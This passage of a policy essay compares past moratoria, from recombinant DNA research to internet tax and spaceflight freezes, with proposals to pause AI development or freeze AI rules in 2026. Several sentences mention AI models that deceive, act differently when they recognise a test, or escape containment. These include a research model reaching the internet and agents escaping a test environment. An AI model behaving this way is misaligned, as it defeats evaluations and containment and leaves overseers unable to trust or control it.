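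A halt might also lead to a sudden jump once it ended, because chip makers would keep producing chips while nobody was allowed to train larger models. If the available computing power doubled every year, developers who stopped for two years could then train a model with four times as much computing as before. They would skip the intermediate models and lose the chance to study them. Sanders's moratorium on data centers would limit this buildup, and the treaty would keep the chips in monitored facilities. Companies might also order fewer chips if they could not use them for larger models, although they need many to serve existing customers. Pacing avoids most of the problem because training continues.

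Amodei also thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, let alone deceive people or launch cyberattacks, so safety researchers could learn little from them. Pausing then to study such behavior would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, researchers had real incidents to study and could use a pause to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

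The 2023 signers wanted to use the pause for safety protocols and outside audits. Governments could also have set up a testing agency or a register of chips without more capable models. These tasks were still mostly undone when Amodei wrote the September essay, so an earlier pause could have been useful if someone had taken them on. Amodei's objection is stronger for technical research, because a long halt in 2023 would have delayed the models that researchers now learn from. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter that has published the Institute for Progress's work on the subject, adds that people could use the extra time to improve security at biology laboratories.

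Others asked who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Enderle had called the June post strategic marketing. A leading company gains if its competitors slow down with it. That doesn't show the risk is unreal, but it is a good reason to have a public body set the limits and check that companies follow them. Amodei also wants a law, though one that Anthropic has helped to write.

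### Governments in December 2026

The US government has moved toward oversight of AI companies but has not asked them to slow down. In early August it set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord for encouraging steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it leaves the pace of development to the companies.

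The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Governments that want to limit AI together would need a channel like this, but the hotline does not itself limit AI, and the two countries have no agreement to slow its development. In a policy statement, OpenAI has promised to work for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

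The draft SAFE AI Act is the proposal in Congress that comes closest to pacing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but according to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while Amodei's plan relies on independent ones.

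Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed the draft when the new session begins in January 2027, and the power to limit growth was among the delayed measures, the government could not use that power until mid-2028. In September 2026, Amodei warned of a swarm that could take over the internet by September 2027.

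## What decided how the moratoria ended, and what carries over to AI

All three historical freezes that began with a deadline lasted far longer than first planned. The gain-of-function row in the table covers only the 2014 funding pause, because the pause that began in 2025 has not ended.

| Freeze | Planned length | Actual length | Whom it bound | Work done meanwhile | How it ended | Effect shown |
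|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a review, with a conference due in early 1975 | 7 months | Scientists who chose to comply | Containment levels for most experiments | Guidelines | No known violation; the hazard proved tiny |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a review was complete | 38 months | Researchers with federal money | Risk assessment, ethics paper | Case-by-case review | 11 projects halted; effect on safety unknown |
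| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | No date | 11 years so far | Scientists by norm, the FDA by rider | Better editing tools, criteria for a first trial | Still in force | Three births despite the norm; a company looking abroad |
| Internet taxes, 1998 | 3 years | 17 years, then permanent | States and localities | A commission that could not agree | Congress removed the end date | Lost state revenue; no clear gain in internet use |
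| Online privacy rules, 1997 | No date | No clear end | Federal agencies, by policy | Surveys of privacy notices | States passed their own laws | More notices; little sign of better protection |
| Duties on downloads, 1998 | About 2 years at a time | 28 years, with two gaps | WTO members, without legal force | A program that left the main terms undefined | Lapsed | No duties, which were hard to collect anyway |
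| Spaceflight passenger rules, 2004 | 8 years | 22 years so far | The FAA | Late reports, few standards | Still in force until 2028 | Too few flights to judge |

Five things might explain how these moratoria ended: who gained from renewal, what would happen if nobody acted by the deadline, whether there was work to finish during the moratorium, how many people had to agree, and whether evidence about the hazard emerged.

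### Who gains, and what happens by default

A small group with a lot to gain usually lobbies harder than a large public whose members each lose a little. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that end dates strengthen this effect. Legislators can carry out the threat of expiry by doing nothing, so the beneficiaries have to win them over again at every deadline. Kysar quotes a member of Congress's reply to a staff member who asked why expiring tax breaks could not become permanent: "I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed a permanent research tax credit after almost thirty years of renewals, Senate Republicans asked for another extension instead.

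The spaceflight freeze fits this account well. In 2023, the space news outlet Payload reported that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic all wanted it extended. Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Primary Objectives* asks for at least eight more years, and for passengers to keep flying by informed consent indefinitely. Future passengers have no lobby of their own. Axios' *Private human spaceflight regulation is up in the air* (2023) reports that the president of the industry's federation told Congress that letting the freeze expire could harm safety in the long term. RAND recommended letting it expire that same year, but Congress extended it. The two technology freezes that ended also fit, because the organized group in those cases was the researchers, who wanted to resume their work.

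The moratorium on customs duties does not fit the pattern, because the companies that sell software and films around the world had the American government's support and still lost it when two governments objected. The internet tax moratorium is awkward for Kysar's version, because Congress made it permanent, and a Congress that profited from repeated deadlines had no reason to do that. Congress has renewed the embryo-editing rider every year although no industry depends on it. Until 2025 almost nobody had a reason to organize against the rider, and a freeze can last when opposition is weak, even without strong support.

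The default at the deadline did not decide the outcome. If it had, the freezes with end dates would have been the shortest, but those on internet taxes, customs duties and spaceflight rules all lasted 17 years or more. The two shortest freezes had no end dates.

Gersen separates the effort of passing a law from the effort of keeping it. Supporters of a temporary law have to pass it again at each deadline, while supporters of a permanent law only have to block its repeal, which is easier. Temporary laws should therefore lapse often if renewal is hard. But renewal became easy in Congress because members attached the freezes to spending, defense and aviation bills they were going to pass anyway.

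The WTO also bundled renewal with other business, but with the opposite result. *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*, published by the Washington International Trade Association (WITA), reports that members at first renewed the promise on duties without much complaint, but some later came to see it as a useful "hostage" for their aims in other negotiations. Bundling protects a clause when a majority can pass the whole package, but puts it at risk when any one member can hold the package up.

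An end date may do more to get a freeze passed than to end it. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) studied whether a sunset clause, which sets an end date, helps a bill become law. Sponsors may add such a clause because a bill is already in trouble, which would hide any benefit. To address this, they used legislators' number of children as a source of variation in whether bills included a clause. They estimated the average effect on a bill's chance of passage at sixty percent, and at about twenty percent for the bills that did include one. The method works only if legislators' family size affects a bill's fate solely through the end date, which is a strong assumption.

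In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) found that end dates did not raise support for proposed laws overall. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of Medicaid recipients. The law had no end date, had a fixed one, or would end depending on an evaluation. End dates made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators may behave differently from survey respondents. In 2025, cutting the proposed freeze on state AI laws from ten years to five did not save it in the Senate.

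### Unfinished work, many vetoes and late evidence

The recombinant DNA halt and the 2014 funding pause each came with a task and a condition for ending, and both ended after the task was done. But most of the regulatory freezes had a work program too. The WTO's was the most elaborate. Jose describes how members in 1998 divided the questions among four bodies, for goods, services, intellectual property and development, and told the General Council to keep the program under continuous review. When the promise expired, members still had not agreed on what it covered. They had also come to link renewing the promise to reviving the work program, so either side could hold up one to get the other.

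How a moratorium ends seems to depend on whether the people doing the work during the freeze want it to end and have the power to end it. The scientists at Asilomar met both conditions. The FAA finished its reports on spaceflight and told Congress it was ready, but only Congress could act on them, and the companies that were supposed to write the voluntary standards preferred the freeze. The 2025 gain-of-function pause is harder to explain. The government set its own conditions and deadlines, and it alone can lift the pause, but it has missed the deadlines with few consequences for itself.

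The more parties must agree, the harder it is to change the default, but their number doesn't determine whether a moratorium ends or continues. One administration could lift the 2014 pause. At the WTO, two members prevailed over the 164 that USTR counted in favor of an extension, because the moratorium had an expiry date and extending it required consensus. The same consensus rule keeps the freeze on Antarctic claims in place. Having few decision-makers doesn't guarantee speed either, since HHS alone took eleven months in 2017 to set out its review process.

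Evidence about the hazard had little influence on how the moratoria ended. The findings that eased fears about recombinant DNA came in 1977, more than two years after the moratorium ended. The 2014 pause ended without agreement on whether gain-of-function research was worth its risks. Congress extended the internet tax freeze in 2007, a year after GAO failed to find a clear benefit, and later made it permanent. Gersen describes a similar case, a tax credit for hiring certain workers that Congress extended and made permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on employers. Gersen also notes that Congress let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, and concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

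Evidence from a temporary measure can also mislead because, as Gersen points out, people respond differently to a rule they expect to end. A temporary tax break can squeeze several years of activity into a few months and so look more effective than it is. Legislators then extend the measure "precisely when it should not be" extended. A freeze on rules has the same problem. Companies started most of their online privacy programs between 1997 and 2000, when a federal law looked possible, so surveys from those years probably overstated how well self-regulation worked.

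Gersen also hoped that industries would be more truthful if they had to face the same legislators again at the next deadline. Spaceflight companies have faced at least seven such deadlines and still share little safety data. Congress is partly at fault, because it never protected the data from disclosure and never let the freeze on regulation lapse as a penalty.

The rule that a freeze ended when the people it hurt had the power to end it fits most of the table better than any of the five explanations. The biologists of 1974 had paused their own experiments and could resume them, and in 2017 the government was holding back research it wanted to fund. The states that lost internet tax revenue could not repeal that freeze, and neither the FAA nor the companies that want to edit embryos can end theirs. The rule fits customs duties less well. Countries that disliked the promise had vetoes, but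 most had stopped using them by the last night, and the promise lapsed because of a dispute over whether to extend it for two years or nearly five. A rule drawn from seven cases will tend to fit them, so this one needs testing on others.

### Are freezes on rules renewed, and freezes on technology replaced by guidelines?

Four of the seven cases fit the pattern that freezes on rules tend to be renewed, while freezes on technology give way to guidelines. Congress kept renewing the freezes on internet taxes and spaceflight rules. The pause on recombinant DNA research ended in guidelines, and the pause on gain-of-function research ended in a review process. Two cases contradict the pattern. Congress has renewed the freeze on genome editing, a technology, about ten times, and no guidelines for a legitimate trial have replaced it. The freeze on customs duties, which restricted rules, expired.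 Online privacy is weak evidence either way because the policy had no deadline.

Who wrote a moratorium predicts its fate a little better. Congress wrote three of the seven into law, on internet taxes, spaceflight rules and embryo editing, and has kept all three going, even though the one on embryo editing restricts a technology.

American fuel economy standards show that this does not always hold. From fiscal 1996 through fiscal 2001, a rider in the yearly transportation spending law barred the Transportation Department from changing the standards for new cars and light trucks. Carmakers supported the rider, and Congress renewed it five times. Then Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the standards. The academy reported in 2001 that existing technology could cut fuel use considerably, and Congress dropped the rider that December. In 2003 the department raised the standard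 for light trucks in steps, from 20.7 miles per gallon to 22.2 by the 2007 model year.

This freeze on fuel economy rules ended with new rules, and evidence seems to have contributed to that. It is also an exception to the pattern that a freeze ends when the people it harms have the power to end it, because drivers who paid for the extra fuel had no more power over Congress than spaceflight passengers do. The timing does not prove that the academy's report was decisive, because fuel had also become more expensive and sport utility vehicles, which counted as light trucks, had become much more common.

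The other outside case is a technology freeze that has neither ended nor produced detailed guidelines. In 2010 the countries in the United Nations biodiversity treaty asked governments to allow no geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, except in small, controlled studies. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the treaty. In 2012 a private group dumped about 100 tons of an iron compound into the Pacific off Canada, a member of the treaty, to make plankton grow. The member countries reaffirmed the decision in 2016. The rule would predict the freeze's survival, because the freeze has no expiry date, the condition for ending it is vague, and the governments that could lift it lose little by keeping it.

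### The cases nobody remembers

These nine cases are not a representative sample. People remember the 1974 halt because the scientists who called for it announced it in leading journals and wrote about it for decades. The freezes on internet taxes and spaceflight rules stand out because supporters of a freeze on AI regulation cite them. A pledge that collapsed within a week, or a regulator who quietly waited for ten years, would rarely become known as a moratorium.

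Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected a much wider set of examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He looked at technological restraint, meaning any decision to hold back a technology, whether or not anyone calls it a moratorium. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which were designed to spread radioactive dust. Inventors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

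Maas argues that such examples are easy to miss. People remember new weapons and failed treaties more easily than machines that nobody built, and historians may later assume those machines would never have worked. If this is right, most people underestimate how often restraint succeeds. They may overestimate how often named moratoria succeed, however, because a freeze usually has to last a while before anyone studies it.

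Another problem is that some projects on Maas's list were abandoned because they were too expensive or performed badly. Giving up a nuclear-powered airplane is weak evidence that countries will give up something that works. Maas does not use the list to predict restraint in AI. The conditions that helped in the past included slow development with an uncertain payoff, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Maas thinks these are weak or absent in AI. Heritable genome editing, the longest technology freeze in the table, meets most of these conditions.

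### Recombinant DNA and a pause on AI capabilities

People who want AI companies to pause often cite the scientists of 1974, and the comparison is worth taking apart.

NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research, while private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so the US government has no grants to withhold from the leading companies. This difference matters more for the rules that would follow an AI pause than for the pause itself, because NIH used its grants to enforce only the guidelines that followed the recombinant DNA moratorium. Enforcing rules after an AI pause would require a substitute for grants. Control over advanced chips is the most likely one, but it would limit only the amount of computing, whereas grant conditions could specify which experiments to avoid and how to contain the rest.

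Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, fewer than the laboratories that could join DNA in 1974, which could make a moratorium easier. But AI companies can profit from advances they keep secret, whereas the biologists had to publish to get credit, and some of the companies answer to rival governments.

A better precedent for that rivalry comes from 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* reports that some physicists refused, but that certain journals later agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed fewer fission papers in an American journal, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed their government harder to act. Amodei hopes that rivals will follow a company that slows down, but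 the Soviet reaction suggests that some might instead conclude that the company has found something worth racing for. An announced and verified pause would carry less of this risk than a silent one.

The analogy is weakest on commercial stakes. Nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA in 1974. The voluntary halt held before the race for the insulin gene began, and the best-known breach of the NIH rules came in 1977, during that race. AI companies already sell their models and compete hard, so in this respect they are closer to 1977 than to 1974.

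Evidence about risk might arrive quickly in AI. Researchers in 1974 feared accidents that had never happened, whereas by 2026 AI developers had real incidents to examine, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But the evidence may not stay valid for long. Biologists could test a strain of bacterium, find it harmless, and rely on that result for years because the strain stayed the same, while a finding about one AI model may not hold for its successor a few months later. A capable model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Gain-of-function research is the closer match, since AI developers are deliberately seeking some of the abilities that people fear, and more research will not show that those abilities are harmless.

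Containment as a condition for ending a pause carries over better to AI. The recombinant DNA halt ended once scientists had agreed on ways to contain the organisms, before anyone had measured the hazard, and OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed the same logic. A month later a research model reached the internet anyway. The weakened bacteria Asilomar relied on were also hardier than their designers believed. That mistake did no harm because the underlying danger was so small, but AI developers cannot count on the danger being small.

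The history supports a narrow halt of weeks or months, with a known date for reconsidering it, among companies that each have something to fix. It gives little reason to expect rivals to keep a long halt voluntarily. Issues in Science and Technology similarly concludes from three historical cases that voluntary moratoria by researchers have rarely if ever been enough, especially after a powerful technology leaves the laboratory.

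### Internet taxes, spaceflight and a freeze on AI oversight

The internet tax freeze is the favorite precedent for a freeze on AI rules, but mistakes in tax policy cause financial losses. A state can refund a tax it wrongly collected, as the Maryland court ordered in August 2026, and it can count the revenue it loses by wrongly forgoing one. A missing safety rule can lead to injuries that no later law can reverse.

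Legal scholars have run into the same limit when generalizing from tax law. Kysar's case against temporary laws draws heavily on tax provisions. Fagan and Faure (2012) replied in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars* that the case is compelling for tax but that Kysar applies it too broadly. Kysar had already acknowledged that it is weaker for emergency or experimental laws. Fagan and Faure's objection also applies to treating the success or failure of a tax freeze as a guide to safety rules.

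Even as a tax precedent, the freeze shows that the cost of waiting can grow with the technology. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office expected the states with old internet access taxes to lose $80 million to $120 million a year if their exemption ended. In 2020, with the exemption about to end, Bloomberg Tax's *$1 Billion in Taxes on Internet Access Set to Vanish in July* reported that six states stood to lose nearly $1 billion in the coming fiscal year, about half of it in Texas. The two estimates cover different groups of states and probably used different methods, so the roughly tenfold difference is only a rough guide to the growth.

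Spaceflight is the better comparison because it concerns safety, but it supports a freeze on AI rules less than the freeze's supporters suggest. Congress stopped the FAA from regulating to protect passengers, who sign a form accepting the danger, but let it keep protecting people on the ground. An equivalent AI moratorium would suspend rules that protect a product's informed users and keep those that protect everyone else. The 2025 House text made no such distinction, even though a rejected job applicant or a person whose face appears in a fake video has not agreed to any risk. Congress also let the FAA act against a design that had killed or seriously injured someone, and the House text had no similar exception.

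The freezes also differed in whether there were existing rules to suspend. In 2004 there were no federal safety rules for private space passengers, whereas the House text covered existing state laws and, unlike the internet tax freeze, had no grandfather clause. Kysar notes that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to gain one, which may help explain why forty attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors opposed the House text. A freeze on only new laws would probably have met less opposition, but it would have left in place the inconsistent state laws that companies were complaining about.

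General laws against fraud and discrimination would still have applied to AI, as ordinary sales taxes still applied to online shops. This is the strongest part of the analogy, though sales tax is due on an online purchase without anyone having to notice or prove a harm.

Companies made 51 crewed spaceflights in about twenty years, too few for regulators to learn much from, while people use AI systems constantly. A learning period for AI could therefore produce far more evidence. But someone would have to collect it, and a freeze on regulation could block rules that require companies to report incidents.

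Fast change also makes a short freeze worth more than its length suggests. Gersen values a law with a constant yearly benefit by adding up the benefits and giving each later year less weight. If each year counts 90 percent as much as the one before, a three-year freeze is worth 27 percent of a permanent one, and a ten-year freeze 65 percent. A company in a race may care much more about the near future. If each year counts only 70 percent as much as the one before, three years are worth 66 percent of a permanent freeze and ten years 97 percent. On those assumptions, a company that accepts three years instead of ten gives up less than a third of the value. The result changes if the benefit of avoiding rules grows every year, as it might in AI.

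Definitions also become outdated quickly. Congress had to redefine "internet access" when connections changed, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* describes courts facing novel questions as states tax digital goods and services. Those disputes took years to emerge, but fifteen months after the House passed its ten-year freeze, OpenAI was explaining how its agents had escaped a test environment, a problem hardly any state legislators had been writing about when the House voted.

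### Which kind is easier to undo

A freeze on rules with an end date expires by itself, but the rules that follow can take years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA said in 2024 that if Congress let the spaceflight freeze expire on time, final rules would take effect around April 2028, more than three years after the expiry date then in force. The Transportation Department needed only about sixteen months to issue higher standards for trucks after the fuel economy rider ended. It already had a legal duty to set those standards and staff who knew how. An AI regulator would start closer to the FAA's position, unless Congress let it hire staff and draft rules during the freeze.

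The politics also change in the meantime. Kysar argues that once people have used a product for years, they may see regulation as the new risk, even if the product is hazardous. Lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. Gersen worries more that people will overreact to a new and vivid danger, and prefers temporary laws because they give the alarm time to fade before lawmakers make a long commitment. Both errors happen, but a freeze on rules guards only against overreaction.

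Habits formed under a law can also outlast it. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) treats temporary law as a kind of nudge. Supporters of the WTO promise on customs duties did not have to rely on habit, because in the months before and after it expired they wrote the same commitment into other agreements. Although the promise has lapsed at the WTO, a government that wanted to charge duties now would find the commitment still in force almost everywhere it mattered.

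A freeze on technology is usually easier to undo in practice than a freeze on regulation. In 1975, laboratories could resume permitted work as soon as they met the new conditions, and OpenAI restarted its training within weeks. Legal form can make a technology freeze harder to undo. The embryo-editing rider must pass every year, yet the one serious attempt to drop it, in 2019, lasted about a month. Some losses are also permanent. Berg's laboratory never recovered its lead in gene cloning. In AI, a whole country could lose its lead if a rival kept working through a pause, and that would be hard to reverse.

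Ending a technology freeze may be impossible to undo. If a company releases a model that people can download and run themselves, no later moratorium can recall every copy, so a government that resumes too early may not be able to reinstate an effective pause. A government that pauses too long loses time and perhaps its lead, but it can still end the pause whenever it chooses.
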